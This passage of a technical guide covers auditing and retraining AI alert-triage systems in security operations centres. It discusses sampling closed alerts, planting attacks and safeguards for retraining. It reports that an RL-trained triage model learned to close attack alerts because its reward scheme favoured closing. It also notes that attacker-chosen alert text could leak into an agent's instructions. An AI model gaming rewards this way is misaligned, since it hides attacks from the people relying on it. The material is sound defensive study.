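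Spending an extra 30 seconds recording each of 200 alerts a day takes 100 minutes. Software can fill in most of the fields, including the action, the searches, the machine's verdict and the policy, so the analyst only has to enter the outcome, reason and confidence. One entry is enough for a batch of identical alerts if the record shows that the analyst examined only one of them.

### Second review and agreement

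A second analyst can catch some wrong labels, but only if she knows the site and decides without seeing the first analyst's verdict or the machine's. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, three researchers graded the explanations. One, who had seen only written descriptions of the cases, rejected "developer test", the single valid explanation of the developers' traffic, as too vague. A colleague with access to information from the SOC recognised it as correct.

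The simplest measure of agreement is the share of alerts on which two reviewers give the same verdict. When attacks are rare, that share is almost always high. Suppose two analysts review the same 1,000 alerts and each labels 10 as attacks, but only five of those alerts are the same. They also agree that 985 alerts are harmless, so their overall agreement is 99%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

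kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here each analyst labels 1% of alerts as attacks, so chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.02%. Kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A SOC should also report the agreement on attacks because it is easier to understand. When one of these analysts calls an alert an attack, the other agrees half the time.

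Low agreement often means that the categories are unclear. When two researchers on a field study by Kersten and colleagues began labelling what analysts had said, they agreed on 62% of the labels for information that analysts had gathered. They discussed the differences, merged labels that were too similar and rewrote definitions, and in the next round they agreed on 76%. Across the main part of the work, they agreed on 88%. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because they exclude passages that only one of the researchers labelled.

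A SOC could do the same with about 20 alerts at a time, the number the researchers used in each of those early rounds. If two analysts still disagree about an alert after discussing it, someone who knows the site's policies should decide, or the outcome should stay "unknown". The record should keep both original verdicts.

None of these measures would have revealed the 3CX mistake, because two careful analysts who both checked VirusTotal and read the forum would have agreed completely. For an alert like that, the second reviewer should look for a different kind of evidence, starting with what triggered the detector. The detector's vendor can often explain this.

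Few SOCs can review every alert twice, but a random sample is enough to measure how often analysts agree. Beyond that, it makes sense to prioritize verdicts that will create an exception or set the label for many similar alerts, because one mistake there can affect thousands of later decisions.

### Waiting before training

Some errors are discovered only when new information arrives, so a SOC should wait before training on new labels. In the 3CX case, the correction came a week after the spike in detections and 20 days after the earliest activity that Unit 42 blocked. Waiting 30 days would have kept the wrong label out of the training set.

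A month isn't always enough. The 3CX intrusion began when an employee installed a compromised trading program, and MITRE dates the start of the campaign to late 2022. If an analyst had closed an alert about that program as harmless at the time, the label would probably have entered the training data long before anyone discovered the attack the following March.

A waiting period is useful only if the case is checked again when it ends. Software can then rescan the file, check its hash against newly published lists, and search for later incidents involving the same machine or account. If anything turns up, the case should go back to an analyst.

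How long to wait before using a verdict as a label depends on what could change it. The verdict on a scheduled scan that matches an approval on file is unlikely to change within a month, so it can be used within days. A verdict that a new program, or a new version of a familiar one, is harmless should be held for a month or more.

When analysts confirm new attacks, it is safer to write detection rules for them straight away but hold back the training examples until harmless ones from the same period are ready. Confirmed attacks are scarce and their labels are usually well supported, but if they are used for training immediately while most harmless labels have to wait, the newest month of training data will consist largely of attacks, and the model may learn that anything new is suspicious.

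## Measuring attacks among the closed alerts

Good records help only with alerts that somebody examined. When a machine closes alerts by itself, analysts never review most of them, including any attacks the machine missed.

### Why measured recall can look perfect

*The Selective Labels Problem* calls data selectively labelled when people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. Similarly, analysts in a SOC usually learn what caused an alert only if the machine escalates it.

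Suppose a SOC receives 10,060 alerts a month, of which 20 belong to attacks. Analysts correctly judge every alert that the triage agent escalates and never look at the rest. Then the SOC updates the agent:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 200 | 60 |
| Attack alerts among them | 18 | 9 |
| Alerts closed | 9,860 | 10,000 |
| Attack alerts among them (unknown to the SOC) | 2 | 11 |
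| Measured precision | 9% | 15% |
| Measured recall | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 90% | 45% |

After the update, the agent closes more than half of the attack alerts. The SOC's own figures still make the update look like a success, because analysts have less to read, precision has risen and measured recall is still 100%. The SOC has no way to record a miss, so measured recall would be 100% for any agent that escalated at least one attack.

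Medical researchers call the same error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers, then biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find five. Among the people biopsied, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the people with normal scans, so that group probably has about 50 cancers in total. Adjusting both groups this way lowers the estimated detection rate to 57%.

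If nobody checks any closed alerts, the data give only a range for recall. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the limits come from assuming the best and then the worst about every unobserved case. For the updated agent, recall could be anywhere from 0.09% (9 of 10,009) to 100%.

D'Amour encountered this problem while advising a company on small loans, where nobody could find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A SOC is in a better position because it can reopen and investigate a closed alert if the logs still exist.

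### What a clean random sample proves

The simplest audit is to pick closed alerts at random and have analysts investigate them as if they were new. If they find no attacks in n alerts, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper limit of about 3/n on the share of attacks among all the closed alerts.

The rule is based on the chance that a random sample contains no attacks. If a share p of the closed alerts are attacks, one randomly chosen alert has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, and n of them have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of all being harmless. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this last chance 5%. For 300 reviews it is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

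Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons about reports of keyhole operations in which no patient died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the report.

If the SOC reviews 300 of its 10,000 closed alerts and finds no attacks, there could still be up to about 100 attack alerts among the 10,000. These could all come from one noisy intrusion or from 100 separate ones, because the limit applies to alerts rather than intrusions.

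An audit is also likely to find no attacks whether or not the agent has become worse. If one closed alert in 10,000 belonged to an attack, 97% of 300-alert audits would find none. If the rate were one in 1,000, 74% would still find none.

The 30,000 clean reviews needed to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 equal three months of this SOC's closures. Random review alone therefore can't establish that auto-closing is safe when attacks are this rare. It is still worth doing because it can reveal a large failure. If a change in log format made the agent close attack alerts by mistake, and these made up 5% of its closures, 60 random reviews would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

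### When reviewers miss attacks too

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to an audit that finds no attacks.

*Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* includes a formula for disease surveys that accounts for imperfect tests. Applied to an audit of n closed alerts that finds no attacks, it raises the upper limit on the share of missed attacks from 3/n to about 3/(n × s), where s is the share of attacks that reviewers recognise. In Microsoft's phishing trial, that share was 83% without a machine verdict and 54% with a wrong one. At those rates, if reviewers found no attacks in 300 alerts, there could still be up to about 120 missed attacks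 per 10,000 closed alerts with the verdict hidden, or 185 with it shown.

Reviewers should therefore not see the machine's verdict or its explanation. They can still guess the verdict if they know that every alert in the audit was closed, so the queue should also include some alerts the machine escalated. If a few of these are confirmed attacks that the reviewer hasn't worked on, they also provide a rough estimate of s.

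Reviewers should investigate closed alerts as thoroughly as escalated ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks better than it is when doctors check its positive results with a better method than they use for its negative results. A SOC would make this mistake if it fully investigated escalated alerts but gave closed ones a two-minute look.

Reviewers can also mistake harmless alerts for attacks. If they do this with 1% of harmless alerts, 300 reviews will produce about three false reports of missed attacks. A second analyst should investigate every suspected miss before the SOC counts it.

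A second language model can suggest closed alerts for people to review, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that an alert was closed correctly, because both may make the same mistakes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, all five simpler methods closed the same 26 attack alerts. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have had only about nine such alerts in common.

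### Sampling risky groups more heavily

An audit finds more misses if it focuses on alerts that the machine is more likely to have closed wrongly, or on those where a mistake would do the most harm. Good candidates include alerts about administrator accounts, alerts that scored just below the escalation threshold, and alerts that an agent closed after its searches returned no records.

The results then need weights, because the sample no longer resembles the whole. Each attack found counts as one divided by its chance of being in the sample. Suppose the SOC audits the 10,000 alerts closed after the update:

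| Closed alerts | Number | Reviewed | Attack alerts found | Weight | Estimated attack alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky groups | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| All others | 9,000 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 2 | | 10 |

The agent escalated nine attack alerts that month, so its estimated recall is 9/19, or 47%, close to the true 45%. Without weights, two misses in 300 reviews would imply 67 attack alerts among the closed ones and a recall of only 12%.

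If ten of the 11 closed attack alerts were in the risky groups, this audit had only about a 10% chance of finding no attacks, compared with 72% for 300 reviews spread evenly over all closed alerts. If the team had guessed wrongly and all 11 were among the others, the weighted audit would have been less likely than the even one to find any. It also provides less information about the other 9,000 alerts, which could still include about 270 attack alerts even if all 100 reviews there found none.

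When an audit finds few misses, finding one more can change a weighted estimate greatly. The reviewers had a 1 in 90 chance of picking the eleventh attack alert from the larger group. If they had, the estimated number of missed attacks would have risen from 10 to 100, and estimated recall would have fallen from 47% to 8%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported that it detected 100% of cases, after correcting for verification bias. A single missed case among the patients whom doctors had checked would have reduced that to 70%. A SOC should report the number of misses found alongside any weighted estimate.

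*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets two conditions for its exact estimates from selectively labelled data. In an audit, they mean that every kind of closed alert must have some chance of review, and that selection must not depend on information missing from the records. A reviewer who swaps a dull alert for one that looks interesting breaks the second condition, even if the new alert turns out to be an attack. Software should select the alerts and record each one's chance of selection. The SOC can still investigate other alerts that look interesting, as long as it leaves them out of the estimate.

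### Planting known attacks

Random reviews are inefficient because almost every alert reviewed is harmless. Planting attacks is more efficient because every case tests whether the SOC would notice an attack. If 20 attacks are planted and the machine escalates them all, one can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 14% of similar attacks.

Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, describe a tool that plants attacks in four steps:

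1. It stores recorded network traffic from different stages of attacks, such as scanning, breaking in and downloading malware.
2. It joins recordings into a complete attack and changes the addresses to fit the monitored network.
3. It replays the attack into the traffic that the SOC monitors, without telling analysts when.
4. It compares the analysts' reports with the known details of the attack.

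The researchers tested the method on 124 students, who worked in 63 groups as tier 1 analysts for 50 minutes. The students used a university SOC's real tools, with recorded traffic in the background. Some groups had the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers turned off 2,753 rules, mostly about policy violations such as using chat software. Neither planted attack triggered any of those rules, so both sets of groups received the same alerts about the attacks.

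| Groups that reported | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer rules (31 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| The Mirai attack, which raised several alerts | 10 | 12 |
| The Exim attack, which raised one alert | 9 | 17 |
| At least one attack | 18 (56%) | 22 (71%) |
| Both attacks | 1 | 7 |

Removing irrelevant alerts made groups significantly more likely to find the Exim attack. The difference in how often groups found at least one attack could easily be due to chance. The Exim result is more relevant to auto-closing, which most easily misses attacks that raise only one alert.

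The students' success rates are weak evidence of how well working analysts would do. The students had much less experience, but they also knew that at least one attack was coming and earned exam credit for finding an attacker. The tool counted an attack as found if a report named the right addresses, so a group could be counted as finding an attack without understanding it. Rosso and colleagues recommend using many more than two kinds of attack in a real SOC.

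No machine closed alerts in this experiment. For each planted attack that was missed, a SOC with a triage agent should also record whether the detectors raised no alert, the agent closed the alert, or an analyst dismissed it, because each failure has a different remedy.

Planted attacks measure performance only on techniques that someone thought to plant. Canale's detection rules did far worse on attack types written after the rules were tuned, so a library of planted attacks that never changes will make a system look better than it is.

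Unlike a recorded attack, a red team (people hired to attack an organisation as a test) can adapt. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of tests on two organisations. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), three employees at a water utility clicked malicious links, and each click led to a medium-severity alert. The SOC isolated the three machines after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes. If a filter had closed all medium-severity alerts, the SOC would have lost the chance to respond to these three.

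At the other organisation, the red team took over four workstations and security tools raised alerts, but the defenders didn't respond effectively. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* says thousands of routine alerts overwhelmed the defenders. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterwards. Such a test shows how a whole SOC can fail, but one or two exercises a year are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

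### Hunting and tracing back

Threat hunting can find attacks that raised no alert, which audits of closed alerts can't do. Analysts start from a suspicion instead of an alert and search the logs for evidence, such as new administrator accounts that match no approved request. When a hunt uncovers an attack, it is worth checking the closed alerts to see whether the SOC had a warning.

Hunts don't provide a miss rate, because analysts choose where to look. A hunt that finds nothing can also mean the search was poor or the logs were missing. In a 2023 test on a US federal agency, a red team went unnoticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. CISA (2024) says the exercise included work with the agency's defenders to improve their hunting for unknown threats.

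Tracing works backwards from a confirmed incident to earlier alerts about the same attack. CISA describes an intrusion at another federal agency, where attackers broke into a public server on 11 July 2024. Four days later, a security tool on that server detected one of their programs, but nobody at the agency noticed the alert. The SOC discovered the intrusion on 31 July, after the attackers had reached three more servers. One of those three had no such tool, so an audit of alerts could not have revealed what happened there.

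The agency overlooked its alert rather than closing it, but the method is the same for alerts that a machine closed. Yang and colleagues traced 11 successful attacks by matching the addresses of attackers and compromised machines against alerts from the same day. Such tracing can miss relevant alerts or pick up unrelated ones. For two attacks, the incident reports mentioned alerts that were no longer in the logs. For another, two alerts matched the compromised machine's address but had nothing to do with the attack.

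A search limited to the day of discovery would also have missed the federal agency's alert, which came 16 days earlier. A safer search starts from the first known sign of the intruder and covers every account and machine involved. The results may arrive late, since investigations at the supercomputing centre took an average of 53 days.

Tracing can only use attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Attacks reported by users or outsiders are the most informative, because their discovery didn't depend on the machine escalating an alert. If a SOC finds incidents only through escalated alerts, tracing will make its triage look better than it is.

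### A monthly audit for a small team

The plan below is for a team of four whose triage agent closes about 10,000 alerts a month. The amounts are a reasonable but untested starting point. They assume that each review takes ten minutes and that, once the team has built a library of recorded attacks, replaying one and cleaning up afterward takes half an hour.

| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
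| Draw the sample and hide the agent's verdicts | One list, made by a program | 1 |
| Review closed alerts | 60 from risky groups and 60 from the rest | 20 |
| Review known cases mixed into the same queue | 12, including confirmed attacks | 2 |
| Reinvestigate suspected misses | Up to 4, by a second analyst | 2 |
| Replay attacks | 10, including at least 2 new types | 5 |
| Hunt for threats | One suspicion, searched thoroughly | 8 |
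| Trace confirmed incidents | 2 | 2 |
| Record the results and decide what to change | One meeting | 2 |
| Total | | 42 |

This takes slightly less than 7% of the team's working time. The team should draw the sample every week so that it can check the logs before they expire and find a serious failure without waiting until the end of the month. Analysts shouldn't review alerts they have already handled, and the person who plants the attacks shouldn't also judge them.

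If the agent stays the same for a year and escalates all 120 replayed attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.5% on its miss rate for similar attacks. The 720 random reviews outside the risky groups would be much less reassuring, because even if all were clean, attacks could still make up 0.4% of those closures. The count has to start again after a major change to the agent.

When the audit confirms a miss, the team should first respond to the attack, which may still be under way. It should then search the closed alerts for similar cases and stop the agent from closing that type of alert until someone has found the cause. The team can decide separately whether to retrain the model.

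A team that can spare only ten hours a month could replay ten attacks, trace two incidents and review 18 closed alerts from the risky groups. It would have no estimate of how many attacks are among its other closed alerts, and it should state this in its reports.

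## Retraining on feedback without amplifying errors

When an audit finds an attack among the closed alerts, correcting that one verdict is easy. Changing the system so that it handles similar alerts better is riskier, because a change based on a wrong verdict repeats the mistake on every alert of that kind. SOCs can turn verdicts into changes in several ways:

| Form of feedback | What changes | Main risk |
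|---|---|---|
| Exception | A rule stops raising alerts about a particular machine, user or program | An attacker who takes over that machine or account raises no alert |
| New labels | The model trains again on recent verdicts | It learns analysts' mistakes and habits |
| Active learning | The system chooses which cases analysts label | It never asks about attacks that look ordinary to it |
| Rewards | The model earns points for each decision and learns to earn more | The points may favour closing alerts |
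| Edited instructions | The text that guides a language-model agent | Advice that fits a few past alerts applies to all later ones |

### Asking analysts about the right cases

Active learning means choosing to label the cases whose labels should improve a model most. *AI2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example in security. Each day, the system summarises what every user or other entity did, and several detectors pick out unusual behaviour. Analysts label the highest-ranked cases, and a supervised model trained on those labels helps choose the next day's cases.

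The system learns from the labels which kinds of behaviour are malicious, including some that don't look very unusual. In an example from slides published by MIT (2020), an analyst marked ten malicious events that the outlier detectors had ranked low. A model trained on them found 27 more in older data.

The main test used 3.6 billion log lines from about three months, with 318 known attacks. After 12 weeks of feedback, the system found 86.8% of attacks when analysts could review 200 events a day. Outlier detection alone found 7.9% at that limit and 73.7% when analysts could review 1,000 a day.

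The 86.8% is for a system that analysts had already trained for 12 weeks. Over the whole test, the system found 143 of the 318 attacks (45%) when it started without labels and 211 (66%) when it started with labels from earlier incidents (Harris, 2016). By the end, both versions performed equally well. A SOC that installs such a system without past labels should therefore expect it to miss many attacks in the first few months.

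The reported false-positive rate also suggests that the test was easier than live use. At 200 events a day the rate was 4.4%, which implies that the system ranked at most about 4,500 harmless cases a day. The full data contained 70.2 million entities, or roughly 780,000 a day. If the published figures come from a smaller sample, recall at 200 events a day would probably be lower on the full data, because the system would have to rank each attack above far more harmless activity.

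Active learning can save a lot of labelling. Ndichu and colleagues cite a simulation of alert ranking in which it made labels about three times as efficient, though nobody had tested that system in a working SOC. However, active learning selects only cases that its current models score as worth labelling, so it can miss an attack that every model ranks low. Adding a few randomly chosen cases to each day's list gives analysts some chance of labelling such an attack.

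### Learning from every verdict

AACT, the alert filter mentioned in the first section, needs no separate labelling. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how it works at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. The filter predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation, and closes the alert if the probability is low enough.

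Most of the filter's inputs are counts of what analysts recently did. They include how often analysts investigated alerts of the same type over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, for this customer and for all customers, and how often they investigated alerts about the same machine or user. A new verdict enters the counts within five minutes, so the filter's behaviour can change long before anyone retrains it.

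Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a miss rate of 1.36%. Turcotte and colleagues estimated that rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would otherwise have closed, drawn from every alert type. This sampling gives much better evidence than a test on saved data, but the paper doesn't give the size of the sample, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. The rate also depends on the analysts' judgment, because a "miss" is an alert they would have investigated.

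A rate of 1.36% can still mean many missed alerts. In the six months of data that Turcotte and colleagues used for training, analysts investigated 13% of alerts. At that share, 3.1 million alerts would include about 417,000 worth investigating, and 1.36% of those is about 5,700. Turcotte and colleagues report that the misses come to less than one a week per customer, and that in all but two cases the same incident raised another alert that the filter handled correctly. However, they could count only incidents that somebody eventually discovered.

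Both incidents were missed because analysts had mislabelled earlier alerts. Customers usually report such errors, and Sophos corrects the labels before the next training run, but AACT's live counts use the wrong verdicts immediately. Holding labels back for a month would protect the training set but not these counts.

Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to verdicts that several analysts agree on. Weighting by agreement seems better, provided the analysts decided independently. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, experience didn't reliably predict which analysts understood why their verdicts were right.

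AACT doesn't train on alerts that it closed itself, so its own guesses aren't used as correct answers. But excluding these alerts removed 728,834 of about 1.2 million from the training data and raised the share that analysts had investigated from 13% to 34%. A model trained on the remainder will overestimate the probability that an ordinary alert needs investigation unless someone corrects for the difference. The sampled alerts also help with this correction, since they show what the removed alerts were like.

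### Rewriting an agent's instructions

A SOC can also improve a language-model agent without retraining the model. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, describe a system, tested on alerts from a large company's SOC, that rewrites the agent's "skill", a document of a few pages on how to triage one type of alert. Chen and Long work at Baidu, a Chinese internet company. The system works as follows:

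1. It collects 100 past alerts, with analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss them. A language model reads them all and drafts the skill.
2. The agent triages the alerts using the draft. The system picks five for closer study, starting with threats that the agent dismissed and then harmless alerts that it escalated.
3. A language model reads the agent's reasoning on those five, along with the analysts' decisions, and revises the skill up to three times. The system keeps a revision only if recall on the five doesn't fall and either recall or accuracy improves.
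4. If a revision catches every threat among the five, the system tries it on all 100 alerts.
5. After about 1,000 trial decisions, the system picks the most accurate version that caught every known threat. If no version did, all alerts of that type go to people.
6. Once the skill is in use, people check a sample of the alerts that the agent closes. A single missed threat, or a significant fall in accuracy, makes the system start again with recent alerts.

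In one run on alerts about credential theft, a version of the skill gave the right verdict on 94% of alerts but missed one of the eight threats. The system rejected it in favor of a version that was right on 91% of alerts and caught all eight.

Chen and colleagues then tested the chosen skills on 150 later alerts of each type. The table gives averages over three runs, and the last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

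| Alert type | Threats used to write the skill | Threats in the later test | Later threats caught | Later harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50 | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 40 | 60 | 80.7% | 76% |
| Credential theft | 8 | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 9 | 5 | 100% | 98% |

On alerts about suspicious programs, the agent caught about 48 of the 60 later threats, or 80%. Two other methods of rewriting instructions caught only 49% and 58%. A more useful baseline, the same language model without any skill, caught 77%, so the rewriting gained only about two threats in 60. It also raised the share of harmless alerts closed from about 68% to 76%.

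The perfect scores on past threats are also weaker evidence than they look. By the exact calculation behind the rule of three, an agent that catches eight out of eight randomly chosen threats could still have a true miss rate as high as 31%. REFINE's could be even higher, because the system kept rewriting the skill until it caught all eight threats, so they weren't a fresh test.

For suspicious-program alerts, the skill caught 40 out of 40 past threats, which would normally limit the miss rate to about 7%, but it later missed 19%. Chen and colleagues also applied REFINE's final check to a rival method, ACE, which accumulates a long list of rules. The ACE versions that caught all 40 past threats caught only 57.5% of the later ones. The later tests are therefore the ones to rely on, although a test with only five threats, as in the last row, can't rule out a miss rate of 45%.

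The skill failed more safely on credential theft. Its accuracy fell from 91% on the past alerts to 54% on the later ones, mainly because 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs absent from the earlier data, such as new security tools. The skill escalated about half of these alerts, which took up analysts' time, but the agent missed no threats.

In REFINE, a "known threat" is an alert that an analyst escalated. Chen and colleagues treat disagreements between analysts as differences in standards rather than errors. The system can therefore keep an agent in line with a SOC's current practice, but if analysts always dismiss a certain kind of attack, the known threats that a new skill must catch will include no examples of it.

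When REFINE starts again, it uses only recent alerts. Chen and colleagues limit it this way because old verdicts go out of date. For example, once the company has blocked an attacker's address, alerts about it no longer need escalating. But if a kind of attack doesn't appear in the recent alerts, the system can choose a skill that no longer catches it.

### Verdicts that the model influenced

Each of these systems treats analysts' verdicts as independent evidence, but they aren't independent if the analysts have already seen the model's answer. Microsoft's phishing trial gives a rough idea of the effect. If a model wrongly calls 100 attacks harmless, analysts will mislabel about 17 of them when they can't see its verdict and about 46 when they can. If the model closes all 100 without review and the SOC records each closure as a label, all 100 labels will be wrong.

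These wrong labels all match the model's verdicts. Retraining on them makes the model more confident in its mistakes, and testing on them makes it look more accurate. Its next verdicts can then mislead analysts again.

AACT avoids the worst case because it doesn't train on its own closures. However, analysts can see its "threat score" for each remaining alert, with reasons such as how often their colleagues investigated similar alerts. If a low score persuades an analyst to dismiss an alert, the dismissal enters those counts and lowers the score of the next similar alert. Turcotte and colleagues don't measure this effect. Hiding the score on a random share of alerts would show how large it is.

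### Exceptions that hide attacks

Canale tested exceptions in the simulated company described earlier. During a 12-hour warm-up, software learned which rules fired on harmless activity by each user and machine, and suppressed those combinations. False positives fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, while recall fell only from 69% to 60%, a trade-off that a busy team would probably accept.

As described earlier, the drop in recall is much larger than this average for new attack types, where Canale concludes that tuning loses about two-thirds of recall. The exceptions probably caused only part of that loss, since they lowered recall by nine points overall and the rules were written with the older attacks in mind. But exceptions have the particular disadvantage of leaving no closed alert for an audit to find.

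### Rewards that favour closing

Canale also trained a small language model with four billion parameters to triage alerts. It first learned from 1,208 labelled alerts and then from reinforcement learning, in which it earned points for its decisions. Leaving aside points for citing the right evidence, the scores were:

| Decision | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
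| Close | −1 | +1 |
| Send for review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call it malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If p is the probability that the alert is an attack, the average reward is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, for closing it and 0.5p for sending it for review. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below 40%. Under the cost rule, the threshold was about 0.01% for a SOC that considers a missed attack 10,000 times as bad as a wasted check.

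To see how the model handled new attacks, Canale left ten attack types out of training and then tested it on 83 alerts about them:

| Training | Attack alerts closed, unseen types | Attack alerts closed, familiar types | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the labelled alerts | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
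| Two passes through the labelled alerts | 13% | 2% | 89% |

Reinforcement learning made the model close more alerts of every kind, and did the most damage on attacks the model hadn't been trained on. A second pass through the same labels was far safer and closed as many false positives as the first.

When Canale included every attack type in training, one run of reinforcement learning cut wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. A team that ran only this less careful test would have reached the opposite conclusion and released the model as an improvement.

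Canale suspects that the model learned to close alerts because the scores rewarded closing them, but couldn't confirm this because the model reported 90% confidence in every answer. Each run also learned from few examples, because the training method relies on differences in scores and most of the alerts produced none.

Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large didn't reliably reduce wrongful closures, although it lowered the break-even point from 40% to about 15%. Wrongful closures on unseen types fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose from 68% to 70% in another. One reason is that the training method scores several answers to the same alert and rescales the differences between them. If the model only ever closes that alert or sends it for review, the rescaling cancels out the larger penalty. A SOC should therefore test what the model learned rather than assume that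 sensible rewards will produce sensible behaviour.

### Hostile data in training

Attackers create some of the activity that security systems learn from. Harris points out that an attacker who introduces malicious traffic slowly enough can shift what an anomaly detector treats as normal. Feedback from analysts makes this harder, but an attacker may trigger many harmless-looking alerts and hope that analysts get used to dismissing them.

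Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk to AACT low because an attacker would have to fool analysts repeatedly, and a skilled one would more likely try to avoid raising alerts at all. Their reasoning is plausible for a filter that learns from human verdicts, but less reassuring for a detector that updates its model of normal behaviour without them. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with REFINE's alerts or labels.

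A few defences help against both deliberate contamination and ordinary mistakes. A SOC can limit how much any one account, machine or customer contributes to a training set, and wait before training on new behaviour. It can also keep an older model that doesn't update and investigate cases where the old and new models disagree.

Systems that rewrite an agent's instructions need an additional limit, because text from an alert could end up in those instructions. REFINE tells the language model not to write fixed lists of trusted items into the skill, and not to judge a program or web domain by its name alone. Both precautions are sensible because attackers can choose those names, but the model may not follow them, so a person should check the rewritten skill.

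### How SOCs change their rules

Most feedback on detection rules concerns false alarms. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people, from nine organisations, who wrote or managed rules for detecting network attacks. All 17 judged a rule partly by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern: an incident responder, a SOC manager and an analyst with six months' experience.

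Vermeer and colleagues found that the teams they studied had almost no process for learning from missed attacks and mostly tried to anticipate them by following news of attacks elsewhere. One company tested new rules on the traffic of several large customers and deployed a rule if it raised no alerts. This test protects the SOC from a flood of alerts, but a rule that could never detect anything would also pass.

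The sample is small, and seven of the participants worked for the same company, but other work describes a similar pattern. According to *How It's Made* (2026), SOCs commonly adjust rules from outside suppliers by switching them off, and seldom redesign them in response to false positives. Part of the reason, Vermeer and colleagues explain, is that a supplier's next update would overwrite any edits. Switching off a rule removes both its false alarms and its ability to detect attacks.

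This matters for machine learning because models are retrained on the same one-sided feedback. If analysts complain about noisy alerts every day and hear about a missed attack once a year, nearly every change will reduce the number of alerts. A SOC can partly correct this imbalance by counting the incidents each rule has detected, as the SOC in Teuwen and Zambon's study did by matching its incident reports with its alerts. Anyone proposing to switch off a rule should have to check that count first.

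### Safeguards, in order

Each of the following safeguards addresses a failure described above, but no published study has tested them all together. The order matters because the later safeguards depend on the earlier ones.

Retraining should first draw on labels that don't depend on the machine's own output. The safest are confirmed incidents, planted attacks and verdicts from analysts who hadn't seen the machine's answer. A SOC that doesn't have enough of these to train on should save them for testing. Alerts the machine closed by itself should stay out of the training data unless a person has checked them.

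The SOC needs a set of past attacks that every new version of the model must escalate, even if none of them has occurred recently. It should keep these attacks out of training and use them only for the final check. A version that catches every attack in a set of 60 probably misses no more than about 5% of similar attacks. The 5% estimate no longer holds if the team revises a failing version until it passes, so the team should add new attacks regularly. When an old attack no longer needs escalating, a person should remove it and record why.

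The next test uses types of attack that neither the model nor the people tuning it have seen. The new version should catch at least as many of these as the current one does. If training involves chance, as it does in reinforcement learning, the team should train and test the model several times, because a single run can be very misleading.

Every exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. Ninety days is a reasonable starting point, though nobody seems to have tested what period works best. An exception should be as narrow as possible, covering one rule and one program on one machine rather than everything the machine does. Before approving it, the team can replay a recorded attack from that machine and check that the attack still raises an alert. When the exception expires, the next alert goes to an analyst, who can decide whether the original reason still holds.

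Finally, a person who didn't write the change should approve it. Vermeer and colleagues found that some of the teams they interviewed already require a second person to check rule changes, and they recommend making such reviews a formal process. The reviewer needs to know whether an edit changes what a rule detects or only tidies it up. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) describes a way to tell the two apart automatically. REFINE's skills are short enough for a reviewer to read in full, but a retrained model has no readable text to check.

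The most useful evidence for either kind of change is a list of last month's alerts that the old version escalated and the new one would close. If there are 300, the reviewer can investigate a random 60 before the new version begins a staged release. One real attack among the 60 is enough reason to reject the change.

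## Detecting drift, releasing updates and rolling back

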